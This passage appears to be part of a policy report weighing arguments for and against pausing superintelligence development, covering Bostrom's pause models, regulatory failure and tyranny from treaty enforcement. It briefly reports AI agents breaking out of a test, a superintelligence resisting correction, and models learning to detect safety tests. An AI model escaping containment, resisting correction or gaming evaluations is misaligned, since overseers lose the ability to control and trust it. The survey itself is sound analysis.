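Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built the advanced system and before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system instead of weaker predecessors and use it to help with their work. In a more elaborate model, he supposes that from that point research removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that. These numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements.

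In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Suppose the system is five years away, safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause once the system exists is then 1.3 years, exactly as long as the rapid safety progress lasts. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and with 95% it is five years.

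A decision-maker who could also speed up development would often do best to build the system sooner, to reach the period of rapid safety progress earlier. Bostrom sums up this approach of developing quickly and then deploying slowly as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If development can be sped up, the best launch date in the 50% case is 1.3 years from now, well before the system would otherwise have existed.

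He also finds that a fixed pause is usually worse than a rule that bases the launch date on safety tests. In one scenario, tests extend the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In others, they allow an earlier launch because the system keeps passing. The tests he models are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

All this assumes that developers can control the finished system while they study it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence could stop engineers from correcting it, the danger begins when developers build it, and a pause before deployment comes too late. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July had not been released publicly either. They were far weaker than a superintelligence, so the incident doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to doubt that withholding a dangerous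 system from deployment makes it safe to study.

The leading developer would also need a large enough lead to pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that any such lead is now a few months. A pause of more than a year would therefore need an agreement between rivals, probably with governments involved. Someone who accepts his case against a long delay may still have reason to want governments to prepare for a short one.

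### If future generations count

In *Astronomical waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal point of view and gave very different advice. He argued that an advanced civilisation could support an immense number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of good. But he concluded that utilitarians should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

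A delay is short compared with the future it protects. Suppose a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. Starting a thousand years late would shorten that time by a millionth. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than one in a million, even though dozens of generations would die in the meantime. On this view, a temporary delay is almost never a catastrophe, but a permanent halt could be one of the worst possible outcomes.

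The EA Forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects this reasoning. It objects to judging AI by a special framework, in which risks to humanity's existence have extraordinary moral weight, when people judge housing policy, medicine and even war by ordinary standards.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the value of lowering existential risk are much too high. One mistake he describes is ignoring background risk. If humanity runs a substantial risk of extinction every century, escaping one danger may gain it only a few more centuries instead of a billion years. If he is right, the case for very long delays is weaker, and a permanent halt would be less terrible because humanity would have less of a future to lose.

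### Whether standing still is safe

Waiting is also dangerous because something else might destroy humanity before the launch. Bostrom describes a model by Binder (2021) in which it is best to wait until the yearly gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk from other threats. Suppose those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year. Waiting would then be worthwhile until the launch risk had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's calculation for people alive today. Counting future people therefore justifies a much longer, but still finite, wait.

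Some economists go further and argue that slower growth can increase the danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people become richer, they gain less from each further purchase and have more reason to pay for safety, so existential risk rises with growth at first and later falls. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves humanity's chances in the long run, while even a short stagnation could do lasting harm. However, Aschenbrenner adds that if a larger economy makes catastrophe much more likely, and research quickly runs into diminishing returns, disaster may be unavoidable at any rate of growth.

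In a later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. Suppose one level carries a 0.1% risk of extinction every year. The total risk is almost 10% over a century at that level and about 5% over half a century. In a newer version, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025).

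This is a good argument against assuming that a world without new technology would be safe, but it gives less support for hurrying towards superintelligence. The 2024 paper considers progress that speeds up in every sector, so that protective technologies advance along with dangerous ones, whereas a race between AI companies might speed up the dangerous ones first. Shortening a dangerous period also reduces only the risks that build up over time, so reaching superintelligence sooner would not make it safer if most of the danger comes at the moment of launch.

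A commenter named Carl raised another problem in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep building them however rich they become. Growth will not end the danger if rivalry causes most of it.

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about one in three over 40 years. When to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. A much richer future might justify a considerable risk if that value falls slowly, but if it falls quickly, even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a limited amount, and risking extinction for it would be foolish.

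Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on longer lives, because wealth alone may not justify risking everyone's survival.

Models of this kind are easy to get wrong. Tom Houlden's "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk" (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses that allow safety research to catch up. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

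### How a pause could become permanent

A ban could become permanent even if nobody wanted it to. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He describes two ways in which humanity might never build it.

People might keep postponing the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but hesitates at the edge. The shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later, so waiting a little longer always seems better. Similarly, a government might sincerely intend to allow a launch in ten years, then find when the date arrived that the danger was close and another year's wait seemed harmless.

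A launch might also never happen because new people keep taking over the decision. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they can wait for decades. By the time they are old enough to want the launch, they have been replaced by others who also have reasons to wait. In Bostrom's model with 10% progress, someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next year would gain from another year's delay until the launch risk had fallen to about 0.3%. If safety research stalled before then, a succession of such people might never approve a launch, even though each made a sensible choice for themselves.

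The basic model does not lead to endless delay as long as safety research continues. The risk falls each year, so when the people then alive repeat the calculation, the remaining delay is a year shorter. One reader on LessWrong had thought that they would decide each year to wait just as long again.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, since a leading company's voluntary pause ends when a rival catches up. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing. He also thinks officials who adopt a government ban for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

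He doesn't estimate how likely a permanent halt is, and one could be hard to maintain. If building superintelligence becomes cheaper every year, as the essay in Persuasion warned, a ban would have to keep getting stricter to work. It would have to keep working for centuries, through wars and changes of government, to deprive humanity of most of its future. But for people alive today, a 60-year ban would be almost as bad as a permanent one.

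Ord prefers an open-ended moratorium, which hesitant leaders could prolong by doing nothing. They would have to act to extend a pause with an expiry date. But if they failed to agree on an extension, development would resume on schedule, even if the danger was as great as before.

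## The view that badly made rules would increase the danger

Some people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and still oppose most proposals to regulate it, because they expect the laws governments actually pass to make a catastrophe more likely. Many of them would welcome a rule that prevented one, but they don't expect governments to pass such a rule.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, makes the case through four short stories about laws that backfire. 1a3orn presents the stories as archetypes rather than predictions, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. Each pattern causes its harm only if all of its several steps happen.

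### Why governments might write bad rules

*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a LessWrong post from the same year, blames incompetence and politicians' dependence on special interests. Electoral incentives may matter as much. Voters reward politicians for results they can see before the next election, so politicians gain little from a law that prevents a disaster in 2045. Much of the harm would also fall on foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. This explanation is less convincing for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, since today's voters would then be among the victims.

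Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, add practical reasons in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, and Guha and his co-authors argue that laws can go wrong in the same way. A law may not reduce the harm that prompted it, or it may pursue conflicting goals. For example, if a privacy rule stops a company from collecting data on applicants' race, the company will struggle to check its hiring software for racial bias.

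Their main example of a mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023, students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and received specific advice. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that inspecting laboratories and the companies that supply synthetic DNA might prevent more attacks than restricting language models. That comparison with Wikipedia used chatbots from 2023, so it offers little evidence about what 2026 models add. But anyone who wants to build a virus needs materials, however good the advice, so checks on suppliers make sense either way, and a government can combine them with restrictions on models.

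They then examine four common tools of regulation. Disclosure laws make developers publish facts about their systems, which helps only if someone can collect the facts and an agency can check them. Some proposals would require hidden marks in AI-written text, for instance, but experts dispute whether reliable marking is possible. Registration laws make developers tell the government about certain models, so officials need a test for which models to include. A model's size or training computation may not show how dangerous it is, because small models keep catching up with large ones.

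Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they build or release a model. General-purpose models are hard to test because they have no typical use that a test could imitate, as a crash test imitates a typical car accident. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator has to decide which updates need a new licence. Licensing can work for narrower systems. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but Guha and colleagues doubt that the agency's methods and timetable would suit frontier models.

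In an audit, independent experts check a system against a standard. Guha and colleagues are more hopeful about auditing, provided that auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. Auditing is hard to do well even in finance, which has settled standards and, in the United States, a board that inspects the auditors. In 2022 the board's staff found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed.

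Despite these concerns, Guha and colleagues want developers to report harmful incidents, because companies learn about new dangers before governments do. They also want a public body to supervise private auditors, but they advise against creating a single powerful AI agency.

### Compliance in place of safety work

In 1a3orn's first story, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. She suspects a new model has dangerous capabilities nobody has found, but her manager orders her to work on something else. The model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and a federal agency won't approve its release until the company fixes this. Congress passed the agency's rules before a crucial invention, and everyone involved knows the rules are out of date.

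A law like this increases the danger only if the company takes people away from useful safety work instead of hiring more. A rich company can usually afford to hire, but few people are good at finding unfamiliar dangers, so hiring them may take time. The company must also have been willing to continue the useful work if there were no law. Alice had already searched for two months without finding anything, and her manager's boss was losing patience. Commercial pressure might soon have ended her search anyway.

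Researchers have estimated what compliance costs, but not what it displaces. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Act could cost the developers of some systems as much as €400,000, or raise development costs by up to 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the same 17% figure to a 2021 study. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the figure is a forecast about a draft law.

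AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours they would need. Their answers were much higher than the official estimates, which the author takes as a sign that official sources underestimate the burden, but the chatbots' answers are not measurements either. Even an accurate cost figure would not show whether a safety team had given up anything important to comply.

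### Large companies and government contractors

Rules can also leave fewer people in control of AI. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a law requires a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. This ends the development of useful open models, whose weights anyone can download, so people have to buy AI from a few large companies. The companies' profits double. Eventually three of them produce more than half of the goods manufactured in the United States and dictate policy to the government.

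In a third story, an agency that rations computing power turns down a small group that wants to run a harmless experiment on how models work internally. Large AI companies and defence contractors get what they ask for, because they have long-standing relationships with the government and their requests fit the application forms. 1a3orn argues that an agency founded to reduce the risk of extinction won't necessarily act on that purpose, because a coalition with incompatible aims created it and its staff follow procedures.

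There are good reasons to expect rules to favour large firms. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small companies and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act. Large firms can also influence the rules, a problem economists call regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast and officials need expert advice, much of which comes from the dominant companies.

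Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, bankers and the media, all of whom could press a central regulator to protect them. Their influence would lead to too much control over useful applications, but would not necessarily make a catastrophe more likely.

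It is less clear that concentration makes AI more dangerous. With fewer developers, governments have fewer companies to watch, and the race between those companies may slow. But a few companies could become too powerful for anyone to control, and outsiders might lose the access they need to study advanced models. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) credits open-source developers with most of the recent progress in AI safety and recommends rules that favour newcomers. However, openness also helps people who want to misuse a model.

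The United States so far offers little evidence about the effects of heavy rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank analysis covering events up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the modest ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing. This could be a sign of industry capture, but it could equally mean that legislators started with measures they knew companies could carry out.

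### Work that moves abroad, underground or into the military

1a3orn also imagines that a hit film about an AI that kills everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its AI companies. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work now takes place in countries that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did in the meantime, on much weaker systems, turns out to be nearly useless. 1a3orn thinks this exact sequence is unlikely but that something like it could happen.

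The story assumes that other countries have the chips, money and engineers to replace the American companies, and that they would be less careful. Even in the story, there is a delay of up to four years, which would be valuable if researchers could use the time well. Guha and colleagues give a reason to take the danger seriously, which is that governments find it hard to stop software from crossing borders. Governments try to control the hardware instead, but companies sometimes alter their products to fall outside the limits.

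*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. This kept a product from Europeans, which is different from driving dangerous research to a less careful country. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) called it "uncertain" whether frontier companies would change their research or investment plans in response to a proposed state commission to oversee them.

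A company can also stay where it is and disguise what it is doing. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs and heavy fines together tempt firms to obey the letter of the law while evading its purpose. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that developers will present dangerous new models as small improvements on old ones to avoid another round of certification. It compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of an older airliner. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

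Bostrom worries that a pause that exempts national security could move AI development from civilian companies to the military. He would expect this shift to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and democratic oversight, a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

Such an exemption is plausible, since governments seldom like to bind their own armed forces. Even the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. It is less certain that armed forces could take over the work, because frontier AI requires enormous data centres and engineers who now work for private companies, some of whom would refuse to join a secret programme. Militaries are also already acquiring AI without a pause, so only the additional shift to military development that a pause would cause counts against it.

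### Progress that builds up during a pause

If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately train far larger models, because chips would have kept improving. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much more computing power the leading developers could use for training if unrestricted. If the available power doubled every year, they could use 32 times as much after five years. Without the ban, they would have built several intermediate generations of models and could have learned from each.

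A jump of this kind need not take AI beyond the level it would have reached without the pause. AI Impacts leaves open whether developers would catch up to that level or resume their old rate of progress from a lower one. An overhang makes the pause harmful only if the sudden jump adds more danger than five extra years of safety research remove. The weaker claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it seems is much easier to defend, and *Against “argument from overhang risk”* says people often confuse the two.

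*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. That is some reason to doubt the overhang argument, although few governments have ever halted a fast-moving technology and then released it all at once.

The size of an overhang also depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped only the training of new models, companies would still want chips to run the models they already sell, and that hardware would be ready for training when the pause ended. If the pause frightened investors away from new data centres, developers could not make up for the cancelled projects in the first month after it ended. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will take four or five.

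MIRI's proposal would reduce the overhang by restricting computing power and research. But the longer such restrictions last, the more computing power and research governments have to suppress. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause holds until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can control the models.

Some critics add that safety researchers learn most from advanced systems, so a pause would slow their work too. Before 2020 they had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, and much of their theoretical work has proved irrelevant to today's models. One reply to Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 post on the EA Forum, is that it argues against a temporary halt by a few countries, not a stopgap while governments negotiate stronger international rules. If those rules took over when the stopgap ended, there would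 be no sudden release, but safety researchers would still lack new systems to study.

### Warnings that lose their force

Campaigning for a pause could do harm even if no government agrees to one. Bostrom suggests that if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the public will stop believing those who gave the warning. AI companies might also unite against the campaign, play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. If some campaigners turned to violence, AI could become so divisive that legislators could no longer pass careful laws.

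Guha and colleagues cite an earlier fear about synthetic biology as a reason to be wary of similar fears about AI. In 2010, after the biologist Craig Venter announced what he called the first life form to come "out of a computer", commentators feared that amateurs would soon create deadly viruses at home, but this hadn't happened by 2024.

But a warning can regain credibility. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Developers kept training them, and no catastrophe followed. In September 2026 several leading companies nevertheless supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Public trust in a warning seems to depend on what AI can do at the time as well as on whether earlier warnings came true.

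### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom thinks the likely failures depend on who imposes the pause. He finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer most attractive, since it needs no new agency and is unlikely to become permanent. If the danger were obvious by the time a competitor caught up, the competitor might agree to stop as well. But the leader has little time to spare and may decide not to use it for a pause.

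A moratorium by a single government could last longer. It would also bring more bureaucracy, a greater risk that AI development moves into the military, and more opportunity for people in power to use AI to entrench themselves. Other countries could continue development. In theory, a government could avoid a complete ban by allowing any system that meets a safety standard, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could define the standard precisely enough. Guha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about licences.

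An international prohibition could avoid some of these problems if it covered military projects and inspectors could verify compliance. But strict enforcement would risk a permanent ban and perhaps a worldwide tyranny. If enforcement were loose, development would continue only in secret programmes and in the least cooperative countries. Governments might also accuse one another of cheating, which could lead to conflict.

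He sees more promise in smaller agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and both were about to build dangerous systems, neither could safely stop alone. The two governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

Several items on Bostrom's list are ways a pause could fail. If research continues in secret, or companies fill in forms while building the same systems, the world may be no worse off than if nobody had tried to pause. To show that trying is harmful, one must also show that secret research is more dangerous than open research, or that the forms replace something better. Bostrom also mentions that a failed attempt could help, since governments and companies might fund more safety research as an acceptable alternative to a pause.

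### Whether having no rules would be safer

Aviation is the standard counterexample. Flying is extremely safe, and a reader of *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* credited regulation for this. Yet aircraft makers face a lot of paperwork, a few large firms dominate the industry, and the 737 MAX showed how far a manufacturer could influence its own regulator. If the reader is right, regulation can have all the faults 1a3orn describes and still do much more good than harm.

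The comparison with aviation has limits. Everyone agrees on what a safe flight is, and investigators can learn from each crash, but experts on AI disagree about whether present methods will level off harmlessly or kill everyone. A law may therefore only enforce the opinion of whoever won a political struggle. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but a much weaker one against a duty to report accidents, which helped make aviation safe and would help settle the disagreement about AI.

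Most of these harms can also occur without regulation. Competition gives managers a reason to cut short a search like Alice's, and the cost of computing power already favours the largest companies. Armed forces buy AI whether or not civilians are allowed to develop it. If companies have captured a regulator, abolishing it leaves them in charge. A fair comparison should therefore count only the harm that regulation adds. The reader who pointed to air safety also argued that the state has to protect the public from dangers that no company has an incentive to prevent.

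Badly made rules might even help by accident, if they slow every developer. Licences and paperwork make AI more expensive to develop, and people who want more time for safety research could welcome the delay. But if the rules slow only the companies that obey them, careless companies gain an advantage.

The mechanisms also apply to some laws much more than others. A national ban on frontier AI could trigger nearly all of them, while a law that protects whistleblowers gives nobody a reason to emigrate and creates no overhang. Some people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence support weak rules for now. They argue that tests, incident reports and whistleblower protections could reveal an alarming failure in time for governments to respond, and that officials will need a way to monitor developers before they can enforce stronger rules.

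Supporters of weak rules acknowledge several drawbacks. Campaigners could spend the same time on stronger laws, and the rules may delay useful technology. Companies that have to publish a safety plan and follow it may write a vaguer one. Safety tests become less reliable as models learn to detect them. Legislators might also decide that they have already dealt with AI and refuse to do more, though a first law could instead make the next one easier to pass, and there are historical cases of both. Psychologists have found mixed evidence that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one, and they studied individuals rather than parliaments.

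## The view that enforcing control could lead to lasting tyranny

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would work only if someone could find and stop violators in every country for as long as the danger lasted. Some writers fear the institutions that would enforce the ban more than they fear the technology. They argue that a body strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might also be too powerful to remove, and that people could then live under an oppressive government for centuries.

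### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one only by luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

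Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and they could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

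The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

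Milder remedies would not work against every black ball. Censorship only delays rediscovery, restricting materials fails if everyone already has them, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom therefore considers constant surveillance of individuals, combined with a global authority that can compel states. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour so that officers can intervene. He estimates the cost at about $140 per person per year, which he considers affordable. Because such a system would take years to build and a black ball might come with only days of warning, governments might have to build it in advance and leave it on standby.

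Bostrom calls the standby version "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a real risk. Surveillance could help despots defeat rebellions. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests designing the system so that it runs only if several independent bodies consent, but leaves open how well this would work. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance and global government, which people would still have to weigh against the reasons he leaves out.

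Training frontier AI still takes thousands of expensive chips, which are much harder to get than the battery and the glass, so governments can monitor the chips instead of the people. That would change if anyone could build a dangerous system on an ordinary computer.

### Why a world government might never fall

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the opposite danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. Totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession plans, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died.

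Caplan argues on the economics website Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to people who are equally committed. As long as free countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders have contact with them or fall dangerously far behind, and the contact weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no free rivals to keep up with, and no foreign army could overthrow it. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by emigrating.

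In the chapter, which he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, it comes to about half a percent per century. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified.

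These numbers are based on a handful of regimes, nearly all from the twentieth century. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice while bordering a free and much richer country, so rivals may do less to bring down a tyranny than Caplan supposes. If so, a world government would remove a weaker safeguard than he thinks, but tyrannies in general would be harder to end than he supposes.

### Whether a global state would reduce the danger

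The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall, so even someone who cared only about that risk should oppose it. A state with a mandate to prevent catastrophe for centuries must stay in power, which gives it a reason to crush dissent. It would also have a reason to block harmless inventions that might enrich a group that could challenge it, as merchants and industrialists once challenged Europe's landowners. It would want AI and nuclear weapons to enforce its rules, so it might develop the most dangerous technologies itself while preventing everyone else from working on defences.

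As evidence, the essay lists mass killings by governments, including those by the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. None of these killings reached Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity, but the essay describes them as the closest humans have come to it. The killings show what governments can do to people under their control, but they provide little evidence of how likely an agency of weapons inspectors is to turn into such a government.

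*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes instead to let technology advance quickly on many fronts, so that inventors find antidotes to dangerous inventions in time. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, could make an engineered virus much less dangerous without anyone watching every laboratory. Readers on the EA Forum objected that an antidote protects nobody until people have produced and distributed it, whereas someone may need to use a weapon only once. The author replied that "antidote" should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both appeared together. This definition makes the argument consistent, but it leaves open whether every danger has such an antidote. It is especially hard to say what would counter a superintelligence that resists correction.

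The same readers thought the essay overstated what Bostrom recommends. One added that unusually strong surveillance could cover only particular activities and end once an especially dangerous period had passed. The essay allows that moderate international oversight of nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology might do some good, so the disagreement is largely about whether governments that start with limited oversight could keep it limited.

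### What inspectors would have to watch

The argument is that an AI ban requires verification, which requires intrusive powers. On this view, those powers outlast their purpose, and AI then makes the regime that holds them too stable to remove.

The first step in this argument is hard to dispute. MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips. Each would want proof that the other had stopped.

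How intrusive the checks become depends on what inspectors need to find. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspection, though private companies could still own the chips. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so the drafters think smaller clusters can safely go without routine monitoring.

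Scher and colleagues also say that monitoring ordinary people's computers would be morally undesirable and may not even be possible. But leaving those computers alone is safe only if the treaty's ban on research holds. According to an estimate they cite, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and the 16 chips could complete such a run in a week. An effective ban on research would slow this progress and so give governments less reason to monitor everyone's computers.

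Small research projects are difficult to find. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. The treaty would leave twice that much unmonitored, so inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, a few of which only help to prevent violations, and warns that some may be undesirable. The table compares some of these measures with the draft treaty.

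| Target | Draft treaty (2025) | Further options (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100s | Registration, on-site inspectors, continuous checks on use | Software that examines users' prompts and the AI's answers |
| Smaller clusters and personal computers | No routine monitoring, but reasonable efforts to track chip sales | Searches of property and computers under international warrants |
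| AI researchers | Interviews, checks on employment, auditors inside some organisations | Lie detectors, sting operations, monitoring software on work devices |

Most people would never meet an inspector under either version, because only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI. Examining prompts would affect far more people. AI companies already screen conversations for some kinds of misuse, but here they would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening was comprehensive. Scher wants automated systems to do most of this work and to involve a human only when they find something suspicious.

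He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects, and whistleblowing gives governments little they could abuse. But he acknowledges that without adequate safeguards, some of his measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a government that wanted to silence a critic at a university could claim to suspect him of forbidden research.

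As AI takes over more of the research, governments would have less need to question scientists, and monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. But AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on personal computers. If a small model could do dangerous research, the treaty's drafters would have to give up either their confidence in the ban or their objection to monitoring personal computers.

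### From inspection to permanent rule

The draft treaty would not create the kind of world government Caplan feared. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise a technical body, and each country could veto that body's decisions. Both countries would keep their own armies and intelligence services. If the technical body's director tightened the limits in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

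The ban itself would be harder to remove, because relaxing it would require both countries to agree. Any country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. Countries outside the Council could recommend amendments but not vote on them, so the arrangement might feel to them much like rule by two foreign powers, though only over AI.

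Precedents are mixed on whether such powers last. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Domestic powers can last longer. A 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default is still in force, though it hasn't clearly outlived its purpose, since nuclear weapons are still dangerous. American export rules restricted the private development of cryptography until the government relaxed them in 1996. Oppression may therefore be more likely to come from national governments that use the treaty as a pretext to act against their own citizens.

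It would also be hard to tell when the restrictions were no longer needed. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work. The people judging this might include officials whose jobs depended on the restrictions.

AI could then make an oppressive government more stable by doing the work of informers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. It could also watch for disloyalty among possible successors, and Caplan warned about this kind of technology. But a ban that worked would also deny rulers more capable AI. This argument is strongest if today's AI is already good enough for mass surveillance, which seems plausible, or if a government bans everyone else's advanced AI and exempts its own.

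A treaty could raise the risk of lasting tyranny even if that risk stayed low. An opponent of the treaty is concerned with how much it would add to the risk that would exist anyway, and neither Caplan's 5% nor the estimate from 80,000 Hours measures that increase.

### Tyranny without a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their treaty, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and they expect one to ten people to control it. If it obeyed them, those people could gain more economic and military power than anyone has ever had.

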